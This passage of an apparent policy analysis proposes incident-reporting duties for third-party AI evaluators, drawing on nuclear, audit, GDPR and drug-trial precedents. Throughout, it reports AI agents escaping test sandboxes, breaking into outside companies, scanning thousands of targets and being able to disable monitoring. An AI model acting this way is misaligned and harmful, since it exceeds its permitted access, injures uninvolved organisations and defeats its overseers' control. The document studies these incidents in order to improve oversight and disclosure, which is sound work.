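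Northgate might have its own duties in Europe, because it holds personal data that it had no right to collect. It would at least need a lawful reason to keep the data, and leaving the list in its logs could break the law. But the duty to notify a breach is aimed at the organisation whose security failed, so it fits the supplier much better than Northgate.

These laws would therefore not require the supplier to do anything until someone told it about the break-in. A call from Northgate would start the supplier's deadline, and the people on the list would then hear about the theft.

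### Lawsuits and investigations so far

California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026, according to his office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which is a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. The laws against both are much older than frontier AI and apply to any business, including an evaluator.

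The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests, and that it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

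OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

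The opening paragraphs of the Attorney General's complaint, which set out the state's case, focus on OpenAI's own research environment and don't name Irregular or any other outside evaluator. They don't break down the figure of 80, so it may or may not include the break-in during Irregular's test. The state also lists 100 unnamed defendants, whom it could identify later, but this is routine in California and doesn't suggest that it plans to add an evaluator.

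The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. The total might be much larger if a court counted misleading statements separately, but an order to change how OpenAI runs its tests could matter more than the money. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

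The complaint's argument about foreseeability could apply to an evaluator that kept using a network after signs of a leak. The nuisance claim would be harder to make against Northgate, because a break-in at one dental supplier doesn't affect a considerable number of people. Northgate could face an unfair competition claim if it had advertised its test networks as isolated without checking that they were.

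Bonta said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. An investigation of Anthropic could lead the state to ask about Irregular's tests, although TheWrap doesn't report that it has.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating AI developers too. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September 2026, in a report that named Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The commission can demand documents from companies it doesn't suspect of wrongdoing, so it could ask an evaluator for its test logs. The inquiry may end without the commission accusing anyone of breaking the law.

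No lawsuit against Irregular appears to be public. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not answer when Martin asked them in August whether any affected organisations were considering legal action and whether police had contacted the companies about possible computer crimes.

### How the threat of a lawsuit affects candour

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose information it wouldn't volunteer. If the dental supplier sued, Northgate would have to hand over relevant logs and emails, and it could face penalties for destroying evidence once it expected a claim. An investigation can also reveal more than voluntary disclosure does, as the figure of 80 shows.

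The same case shows the limits of this route. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes this and says it has worked constructively with the state. A private company would have less power than an Attorney General to insist on fuller answers, and many lawsuits end in a confidential settlement before the public learns much.

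A bigger problem is that a victim has to know about an accident before it can sue. Suppose Northgate expects to pay the supplier $180,000 if it confesses, and thinks there is a 5% chance of anyone finding out if it doesn't. The expected cost of silence is then $9,000. A court could add punitive damages for deliberate concealment, but the US Supreme Court has indicated that these should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. Even at that limit, Northgate would owe $1.8 million if caught, so the expected cost of silence would be $90,000, still less than the $180,000 it would pay if it confessed.

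These numbers are invented, and they leave out some reasons to confess. An early warning lets the supplier change its password before anyone uses the old one again, which may reduce the damages. An employee may also reveal the accident, and Northgate's clients may trust it less if they learn it hid the accident. But Northgate also risks losing those clients if it confesses. Damages alone probably won't make an evaluator report an accident that nobody else is likely to discover. A legislature could set a separate penalty for failing to report, without tying it to the victim's loss.

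According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that its agents could disable monitoring, as well as the company's research on how models become harder to supervise. The state also accuses OpenAI of hiding the full extent of the problem, so publishing less might not have kept it out of court, though a cautious lawyer might still advise companies to do so.

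Under California's rules of evidence, a claimant generally can't use a company's later safety improvements to prove that it had been negligent. This rule would cover any tightening of Irregular's checks, but the company's public account of why they had failed could be used against it. This may encourage companies to describe their fixes in detail and their mistakes vaguely. Irregular's August account fits that pattern, although the company had other reasons to be vague, including its customers' confidentiality.

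Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both published fairly detailed accounts of their accidents within about a week of finding them, so fear of lawsuits evidently doesn't stop everyone from disclosing. But Anthropic can afford a lawsuit more easily than most evaluators can, and the institute is part of a government.

Insurance can make tests safer, but it can also delay warnings to victims. An insurer could insist on closed networks, stored logs and regular checks before insuring an evaluator. Professional liability policies also commonly require the insured company to report an accident that could lead to a claim, and a company that reports late may lose its cover. But that report goes to the insurer, who has no general duty to tell the victim. Policies also commonly forbid the company to admit fault without the insurer's consent, so Northgate's engineer might have to wait for permission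 before telling the supplier what went wrong. Insurers could help by allowing a factual warning that doesn't admit fault.

### Audits as evidence under SB 813

California considered giving certified developers much more protection from lawsuits than it eventually did. The first version of SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm from an AI model that a state-designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May 2025 the bill instead presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a claimant could try to disprove, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Under the law as enacted, an audit is relevant to a developer's liability but doesn't determine it.

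Each version of the rule affects what a lawsuit can reveal. With immunity, a court could have dismissed the supplier's case against A before A had to hand over any documents. With a presumption, the supplier would have had to prove that A was careless, even though A and Northgate held most of the evidence. Under the enacted rule, A can show the court a favourable audit, and the supplier can reply that the auditor never looked at Northgate's network.

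The rule doesn't give Northgate much protection. An audit of A's procedures is weak evidence that Northgate configured its own machines properly. The audit could hurt Northgate if the auditor found that A had given clear instructions to keep the network closed.

BSA objected that the bill gives undefined standards weight in lawsuits and could turn voluntary audits into something courts expect. The concern is fair for a developer that can't tell which standard a court will apply. But expecting audits could help disclosure by giving developers another reason to check what happens during outside tests. Developers might also avoid asking questions whose answers could hurt them in court.

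### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Security researchers have long worried that they could be punished under anti-hacking laws for finding flaws. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and do so in a way designed to avoid harm. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a victim from suing. Campaigners in Britain have asked for a defence for such research in the Computer Misuse Act.

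*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI developers promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing flaws. The European Code of Practice contains a comparable promise. These protections mainly address conflicts between a tester and the developer whose model it tests. They wouldn't protect Northgate from the dental supplier, which never agreed to take part and whose rights A can't waive.

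A law could also protect evaluators after accidents, and could reasonably make that protection depend on prompt disclosure. Northgate might qualify only if it warned the supplier and a regulator within a few days, preserved its logs and had not knowingly let the break-in continue. Unconditional protection would make testing less risky for evaluators but give them no new reason to report an accident.

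Deciding what to protect them from is harder. Immunity from prosecution wouldn't help Northgate much, because an accidental break-in probably isn't a crime. Immunity from the supplier's claim would help more, but it would leave the supplier to pay for Northgate's mistake and give Northgate less reason to prevent accidents.

A better option might be to stop claimants from using a promptly filed accident report as evidence of negligence, much as California already does with repairs made after an accident. Northgate could then explain what happened without having its account used to prove negligence, and the supplier could still recover its losses by proving its case from the logs. This would remove only part of the risk, because the supplier would still learn from the report whom to sue. An evaluator that fears a large claim would also need affordable insurance or a cap on damages, and a cap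 would again leave some victims without full compensation.

The deadline for a protected report should start when the evaluator discovers the break-in, so that an evaluator that notices it months later still has a reason to report it. But only evaluators that search their logs soon after each test should qualify.

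## Reporting duties on outside firms in other industries, and what they would do for AI

Laws in several other industries make outside firms report problems that their clients might prefer to keep quiet. American nuclear suppliers must report defects directly to their regulator. An auditor that finds illegal conduct at a company may have to report it to the securities regulator if the company won't. In Europe, a firm that handles personal data for a client must tell the client about a breach. American drug companies can transfer their reporting duties to the contractors that run their trials. A legislature could apply any of these rules to AI evaluators, but each would need changes to deal with accidents like those of 2026.

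### Nuclear suppliers report directly to the regulator

Nuclear plant operators buy pumps, valves and inspections from other firms, and may be unable to spot faults in them. Since the late 1970s, American suppliers have therefore had to report serious defects to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) themselves, under regulations known as Part 21. The regulations cover "basic components", which are mainly the parts that keep a reactor safe. According to *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, in the federal government's online regulations (eCFR), the term also includes safety-related testing and consulting services, whether the component's supplier or another firm provides them.

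Under Part 21, a laboratory that only tests valves can have its own duty to report, which makes the rule the closest precedent for a duty on AI evaluators. The danger from a laboratory's mistake is that a bad valve may later end up in a reactor. An AI rule would need to work faster than Part 21 does, because an evaluator's mistake can hurt someone uninvolved in the test while it is still running.

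The process usually starts when a firm finds a "deviation", a departure from the technical requirements in the purchase contract. The firm has 60 days to work out whether the deviation could create a "substantial safety hazard", meaning a major reduction in the protection of public health and safety. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report by the 60th day. Once it finds a hazard, even if the defect has hurt nobody, it has five working days to inform a director or senior officer. That person must notify the NRC within two days and follow up in writing within 30 days.

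A supplier that can't judge the hazard itself must tell its customers within five working days of realising this, so that they can judge it. Otherwise, Part 21 doesn't require the supplier to warn them. But its written report to the NRC must include the number and location of the faulty components in use, so the NRC can find the other customers.

A director or officer who "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC faces a civil penalty. The inflation-adjusted maximum is more than $300,000 per violation, and each day can count as a separate violation. Wilful violations can be crimes. The NRC can also inspect a supplier's premises and records, and the supplier must keep a list of its customers for ten years. Purchase contracts must include a flow-down clause specifying that Part 21 applies, but the supplier also owes the duty directly to the NRC, so its customer can't waive it.

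Part 21 covers about 2,000 licensees and other organisations, according to OMB.report's *Reporting of Defects + Noncompliance Revised Supporting Statement*, which reproduces an NRC document. The NRC doesn't know how many are small businesses, but expects that those mostly supply components or services. It attributes most of the burden to determining whether a problem is reportable. Part 21 has lasted for almost 50 years with small suppliers under it, so the burden is evidently bearable in that industry. The rule's survival doesn't show how often suppliers hide defects, since the NRC can't count reports that were never sent.

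### Auditors report when the client fails to act

A company pays its financial auditor, much as developers pay Irregular. The auditor may still have to report the company to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) under Section 10A, which Congress added to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995.

Under the U.S. Code, an auditor that learns of a likely illegal act must tell the company's management and make sure that the board or its audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. The auditor must then report its conclusions to the board only if the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company hasn't taken timely and appropriate action, and the auditor expects to have to resign or depart from its standard report as a result. After that report, the company has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy doesn't arrive,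 the auditor has one more business day to send the SEC its own report, even if it resigns.

With the copy, the auditor doesn't have to take the client's word that it told the SEC. Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against the auditor over a finding, conclusion or statement in its report to the SEC. The SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send that report.

Auditors rarely use this procedure. PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities*, a summary of an SEC notice, reports that the SEC estimates the extra reporting burden at five hours a year for all companies combined, enough for only a handful of reports. The rule may be working well because companies fix their problems to avoid a report. Or auditors may avoid concluding that a client's response was inadequate, since this would probably end the relationship. The number of reports can't show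 which explanation is right. Either way, a regulator that relied on a similar rule for AI would hear about very few accidents.

Section 10A also deals with illegal acts by the client. In an accident like those at Irregular, the evaluator may be the one at fault, and an accidental break-in probably isn't a crime.

### Data processors tell the client

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A payroll company, for example, is usually a processor for the employers that use it. Under Article 33, a processor that becomes aware of a personal data breach must tell the controller "without undue delay". The controller then has 72 hours from when it learns of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put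 anyone at risk.

Only the controller can rely on that exception. The law firm guide *Personal data breaches and notification*, from Bird & Bird, notes that the GDPR gives processors no exemption, so a payroll company that considers a breach harmless must still tell the employer. The same rule would suit AI evaluators well, because an evaluator may not know enough about the client's model to judge how serious an accident was.

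A controller is aware of a breach when it is sufficiently certain that the breach affects personal data, according to another legal guide, *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)*. Authorities can fine a controller or processor up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules. Controllers must also document every breach, even those they don't have to report, according to *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*.

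The processor has no duty to check that the controller notified the authority. If the controller decides that a breach was harmless, the authority may never hear about it.

### Research contractors take on duties in writing

A drug company that sponsors a clinical trial often hires a contract research organisation to run it. The sponsor can transfer any of its legal duties to the contractor, but it must describe the transfer in writing, and it keeps any duty that the document doesn't cover. LegalFix's *Transfer of obligations to a contract research organization* reproduces the rule, section 312.52 of the federal drug regulations. A contractor that takes on a duty must follow the regulations for that duty, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can act against the contractor as it could against the sponsor.

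The sponsor must also give the FDA the contractor's name and address and a list of the duties it transferred, so the agency knows whom to hold responsible. If the duties include safety reporting, the contractor generally has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or 7 days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening.

Elaine Tseng, a partner at the law firm King & Spalding, told a conference that sponsors remain liable after transferring duties to contractors, according to FDAnews' *Sponsors’ Delegation Won’t Transfer Liability to CROs*. She said sponsors once hired contractors mainly to monitor trial sites and recruit investigators, but now outsource almost entire trials.

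This approach would be the easiest to add to the state AI laws because it needs no new definition of an evaluator. It is also the weakest, because the developer and evaluator decide whether the evaluator has any duty. A developer that wanted to control what a regulator heard would not transfer the duty.

### What each model would have done in 2026

Suppose each of these rules had applied to AI evaluators in 2026, a regulator had been ready to receive reports, and the break-ins during Irregular's tests had been reportable. The deadlines would then have depended on when Irregular learned of the break-ins.

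Anthropic says neither company knew about the fault until Anthropic detected it, so Irregular most likely learned of it on 27 July, when Anthropic told it. But somebody may have seen a warning sign earlier without understanding it. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive on 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained that Anthropic hadn't answered his question about whether anyone at either company saw unusual network traffic before 23 July. He noted that an OpenAI team saw its own models communicating without authorisation in late May, before the Hugging Face attack, but nobody escalated it.

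The table therefore also shows what the deadlines would have been if an engineer at Irregular had identified the fault on 1 June, a date invented for comparison. This scenario follows OpenAI's case and assumes that Irregular told OpenAI two days after learning of the fault, as it did in July.

| Model | Who would have told whom | Deadline if Irregular knew on 27 July | Deadline if Irregular knew on 1 June | Would clients sharing the fault have been warned? |
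|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear suppliers | Irregular tells the regulator | 29 July if it judged the hazard at once; 4 October if it used all the time allowed | 3 June or 9 August | Only if Irregular couldn't judge the hazard itself, or the regulator passed on the warning |
| Company auditors | OpenAI tells the regulator, or Irregular does if OpenAI doesn't; applies only if OpenAI failed to fix the problem | 30 July for OpenAI, 31 July for Irregular | 4 June for OpenAI, 5 June for Irregular | No |
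| Data processors | Irregular tells OpenAI, and OpenAI tells the regulator | 1 August for OpenAI; no fixed date for Irregular | 6 June for OpenAI; no fixed date for Irregular | Only clients whose own models had broken in |
| Research contractors | Irregular tells the regulator if the contract transferred the duty; otherwise OpenAI does | 11 August for Irregular or 13 August for OpenAI | 16 June for Irregular or 18 June for OpenAI | No |

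If Irregular knew on 27 July, the rules would have made little difference to OpenAI's case, since OpenAI published its own account on 4 August. They would have mattered more for Google. Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July, so under the data processor model Google would have had to notify the regulator by 3 August at the latest, more than six weeks before it said anything publicly. However, a data controller doesn't have to report a breach it considers low-risk, and Google could have made a similar argument. It told the Guardian that the incidents didn't need public disclosure because the models hadn't damaged the companies, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

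Under the auditor model, Irregular could have decided that Google had acted appropriately by making sure the three companies knew about the fault, in which case neither Google nor Irregular would have had to report it. Under the nuclear model, Irregular would have had to report the fault whatever Google thought.

If Irregular had known on 1 June, a prompt warning to Anthropic might have stopped its internal research model from scanning about 9,000 targets and breaking into a company, an incident that Casar's letter dates to June. None of the four reporting models in the table would have guaranteed that Anthropic received such a warning.

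The nuclear model also allows too much time. An evaluator that noticed the fault on 1 June and used all the time allowed could have waited until 9 August to notify the regulator, five days after OpenAI's public account. The 60 days may suit an engineer working out whether a valve could fail in an earthquake, but an open network connection takes much less time to understand.

If nobody at Irregular had noticed anything, no deadline would have started under any of the reporting models. Section 10A comes closest to solving this, because it requires audits to include procedures designed to detect certain illegal acts. A research contractor may also have to look for problems if the sponsor has transferred monitoring to it. But under Part 21, "discovery" means completing the document that first identifies a problem, so a firm that is slow to write things down gets more time.

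Part 21 might not have covered the open connection, because it generally defines a deviation as a departure from what the contract specified. Anthropic described the fault partly as a misunderstanding about internet access. If the contract never specified a closed network, leaving it open wouldn't have been a deviation. An AI rule should therefore define a reportable event by what happened, even if the contract was vague.

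None of the four provisions requires the outside firm to tell an injured third party either. In a nuclear emergency or a drug trial, the regulator and the regulated company usually know who is in danger. After a model breaks into a dental supplier's systems, the evaluator may be the only one who knows the supplier was affected, so an AI rule would need to require that the supplier be notified too.

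### Choosing which evaluators to cover

The choices from here on are analysis, except where they are attributed to someone.

A legislature first has to decide how broadly the duty should apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that thresholds for reporting and other duties should follow from the policy's goals, and that thresholds are imperfect but often necessary. Here, the goal is to protect outsiders from a capable model that escapes a test. The threshold should depend on the test rather than the firm's size, because a three-person firm that leaves its network open can do as much damage as a large one.

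A rule could cover any organisation that runs another company's frontier model when the model is unreleased or has some safeguards switched off. This would include Irregular, METR and a university laboratory with special access, but not a student who tests an ordinary subscription product. Part 21 similarly exempts suppliers of off-the-shelf items from reporting defects in them. A legislature could narrow the rule to tests in which the model tries to attack a computer network, but this would miss a theft of an evaluator's access to an unreleased model.

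Small evaluators could object to the cost. The NRC's experience suggests that they would spend more time deciding whether to report than reporting, so the best way to save them money is to make the decision easy. They could determine whether a model entered a computer without its owner's permission much more quickly than whether an event materially increased catastrophic risk. There also shouldn't be many reports. Irregular put its incident rate below 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, so a firm that ran 20,000 a year at that rate would expect fewer than two incidents.

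The evaluator would also have to search its logs, which could cost more than the reports. A legislature could let small firms use a simple automatic check where the network is supposed to be closed, since any outside connection is then suspicious. The developer could pay for the search as part of the test, since it benefits from the results and checking a few thousand runs costs little compared with training the model.

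Developers might respond by moving tests in-house or hiring foreign evaluators. An equal duty on developers to report accidents in their own tests would remove the advantage of moving them in-house. To cover foreign evaluators, the law could follow Part 21 and require a flow-down clause in every testing contract, so that a developer covered by the law could hire only evaluators that accept the duty. The state might still struggle to fine an evaluator with no presence in the United States, but it could fine a developer that hired one without the clause.

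### Choosing which events to report

If the duty depended on damage, companies could stay quiet for the same reason Google did. A rule should make unauthorised entry reportable even if the model stopped and took nothing. The owner of the system still needs to know that its password was easy to guess, and a regulator can't see a pattern if each company decides for itself which break-ins were harmless.

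Near misses are harder to define. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, GPT-5.6 Sol used a public service to make a server inside the test reachable from the internet. The server held code for attacking a known weakness in software on the test network. According to OpenAI, the set-up didn't work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server. Nobody was harmed, but the next attempt might have succeeded, and other evaluators could learn from the incident.

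In the same test, Sol used a login token that a different developer's model had left publicly accessible. A mistake by one developer's model can therefore help a competitor's model go further, which is a good reason to tell both developers about such mistakes.

If every near miss required a report, the regulator might not be able to find the important ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how to handle incident information among the early choices that will affect how California manages AI risks for years. It also concludes that the state will need to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

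A rule could separate events by how much they matter to other people:

- If a model entered or damaged an outside system without permission, or someone stole access to an unreleased model, the evaluator would report within 48 hours.
- If the evaluator found that a supposedly closed network had been open, it would warn every client that had used the network within 48 hours and tell the regulator within five working days, even if it knew of no break-in.
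- Other near misses would go into a register that the regulator could inspect, as the GDPR requires for breaches too minor to report.

The middle group would cover Northgate's open connection before anyone knew whether a model had used it, so Clients B and C could check their own records while Northgate was still reading its logs.

The rule would also have to specify how to count incidents, since Irregular and its critics disagreed over whether the 2026 break-ins were one issue or several. An evaluator could file one report for each fault, as long as the report listed every client, model and outside system involved. Nine break-ins from the same fault would then require one form instead of nine, and the form would still show how many there were.

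### Keeping realistic tests possible

Irregular argues that some "threat scenarios lose fidelity" without internet access. An evaluator worried about having to report accidents might run tests offline, test less ambitious attacks, or stop testing the most capable models. The developer could then release a model without knowing what it could do, which might hurt more people than a testing accident would.

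The rule can reduce this risk by not requiring reports of internet access itself. Before a test, the evaluator and developer would write down which outside systems the model may contact and for what purpose. Downloading a tool from an approved site wouldn't require a report, but using the same connection to guess a stranger's password would. The written plan would also prevent misunderstandings like the one between Anthropic and Irregular.

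Some evaluators might write a plan that lets the model contact anything. To prevent this, the law could specify that a plan can't permit entry to a system without the system owner's consent. A developer can accept risks to its own computers, but it has no right to accept them on behalf of the dental supplier.

Evaluators might also respond to a reporting duty by running the same tests but reading fewer logs, so they would need a duty to check for incidents too. The evaluator could have 14 days after each test to check for unauthorised contact. The reporting period would start when it found any or, if it missed contact that a reasonable check would have found, when the 14 days ran out. Google's incidents happened in May, so even if the tests had ended on 31 May, Irregular would have had to find the incidents by 14 June and report them by 16 June, about three months before the public learned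 of them.

Irregular has warned that monitoring tools flag most of what a model does in a hacking test, so 14 days may be too short for tests that deliberately give the model internet access. A legislature could allow more time for those tests if the evaluator also monitored the connections in real time. The UK AI Security Institute detected its accident from unusual data transfers three days after the test began, which suggests that network monitoring can work when reading every transcript is impractical.

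### Choosing who receives the report

A duty to tell only the developer would be the smallest change, since many evaluators already do so voluntarily. It would also leave the most discretion with a company that may be embarrassed by the accident. Nuclear rules avoid this by sending the report to the regulator. For AI, it is probably best to notify the regulator and the affected developer at the same time, so that the developer can stop the test at once but cannot delay the report.

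Someone also has to notify the injured party. The rule could require the evaluator to do this unless the developer had already agreed in writing to do it and sent proof within a day. If neither could identify a system's owner, the regulator could ask the company that hosts it. This would have helped Anthropic, which by 30 July had reached only two of the three organisations in its first set of incidents.

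Developers and regulators might complain about receiving two reports on the same event. Part 21 excuses a supplier from notifying the NRC if its director actually knows that someone else has done so in writing. A plant operator that reports a defect under the NRC's rules for operating plants also doesn't need to report it again under Part 21. An AI rule could combine the supplier's exception with the auditor's right to a copy, and excuse the evaluator once it had a copy of the developer's report and had confirmed that the report covered all the affected systems.

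The excuse shouldn't be too easy to use, because two accounts can be more informative than one. Irregular traced the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic described three. A regulator that had both reports in August could have asked about the difference. A good compromise would let the evaluator and developer file jointly, provided each could add its own comments.

Duplicate reporting across borders is a bigger practical problem. The same accident could involve a Californian developer, an Israeli evaluator and a victim in France. States could at least accept one another's forms, and if Congress ever passed a short federal law, it could replace those forms with a single report. Until then, California could let an evaluator satisfy its duty by sending a copy of a report made to another government, if it contained the same information.

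### Protecting sensitive information

An accident report could help attackers by revealing an unpatched weakness at the dental supplier, a way out of a test network or the abilities of an unreleased model. Anthropic said in July that it would publish one lightly redacted transcript but withhold others for now to protect the affected organisations. Irregular wants companies to share transcripts only under "a carefully tailored framework set up ahead of time".

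These are good reasons to limit the first report's contents. On the second day, a regulator needs to know when the accident happened, which outside systems the model contacted, which clients used the same environment, whether the connection is still open, and who has told the victims. It doesn't need the full transcript, so the evaluator could leave out the model's reasoning and any stolen data.

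The regulator should be able to see the rest later. The NRC can inspect a nuclear supplier's records on site, so the supplier doesn't have to send everything in. A similar power would let a state official read an evaluator's logs on the evaluator's own computers, which would reduce the chance of a leak from state computers. Without such a power, officials have to rely on persuasion. Casar wrote that Anthropic had refused to release the logs he asked for and hadn't said whether it had told any government body about other cases in which its models went outside their limits.

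Other evaluators could be making the same mistake, and they can't learn from a report that is kept secret. The regulator could send all covered evaluators a short technical warning within days, then publish a fuller account once the victims had fixed their systems. This account could name the evaluator and the developer, but not the victim unless the victim agreed. Customers and future clients have a fair interest in knowing who had the accident, and anonymity would let a careless firm have several without anyone noticing, so the two firms should be named even though it would be uncomfortable for them.

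The recipient of a warning could also misuse it. If Northgate tells B that its network was open, B might guess that A's unreleased model was running on it then. The evaluator can lower this risk by sending the same notice to every client that used the network, giving the range of dates when it was open but not who ran tests on which day.

### Protecting those who report

Several evaluators have told legislators and reporters that they fear losing access if they upset a developer. So far there is little sign that developers punished Irregular for its accidents. Anthropic thanked it for helping with the investigation and said it looked forward to joint work on security, and OpenAI said it would continue the partnership. These statements are weak evidence, because both companies had reasons to be polite in public and neither faced an evaluator that had gone to a regulator first.

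A legal duty to report would itself give evaluators some protection. If every covered evaluator must report, a developer gains little by replacing one with another. An evaluator can also tell an unhappy client that it had no choice, which is easier than explaining a voluntary decision to go to the authorities. Confidentiality clauses usually make an exception for disclosures required by law, and a duty would let evaluators use that exception without renegotiating their contracts.

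Developers could still retaliate in ways that are hard to prove, such as offering less testing time. The law could ban retaliation and require developers to give the regulator their reasons if they end or cut back a contract within a year of a report. This wouldn't help much if the developer let the contract expire. Having the state assign evaluators, which California's November report suggests considering, would give stronger protection but would be a much larger change.

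Evaluators also need some protection from lawsuits. Bommasani and colleagues called for safe harbors for third-party evaluators, so that more comes to light than developers disclose themselves. For accident reports, Section 10A is a useful starting point. It protects auditors' statements about someone else's conduct, which takes little away from victims. But an evaluator may be reporting its own mistake, so copying Section 10A's wording could limit a victim's claim against it. The law could instead stop a developer from suing over the disclosure itself while leaving the dental supplier free to sue over the break-in. It could also limit the use of the report as evidence of negligence.

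Individual staff need protection too, because an engineer may notice an accident that the firm's managers would rather not report. Part 21 allows people and firms outside its scope to report defects voluntarily, and the NRC withholds their identity as far as the law permits. An AI regulator could do the same for an evaluator's employees and subcontractors. In a firm of ten people, though, managers may still be able to work out who made the report, so the ban on retaliation would also have to cover how the evaluator treats its own staff.

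The penalty for silence should depend on whether the evaluator knew about the accident. A firm that missed it despite a reasonable search should face little or no fine, since the risk of a large one would discourage firms from taking on difficult tests. A firm that knew and said nothing should face a fine that grows each day, so that it still has a reason to report late. Part 21 applies its penalties to directors and officers personally, which would be useful against an evaluator with little money. Legislators might prefer to reserve personal penalties for deliberate concealment, because a small non-profit could otherwise struggle to find anyone willing to run it.
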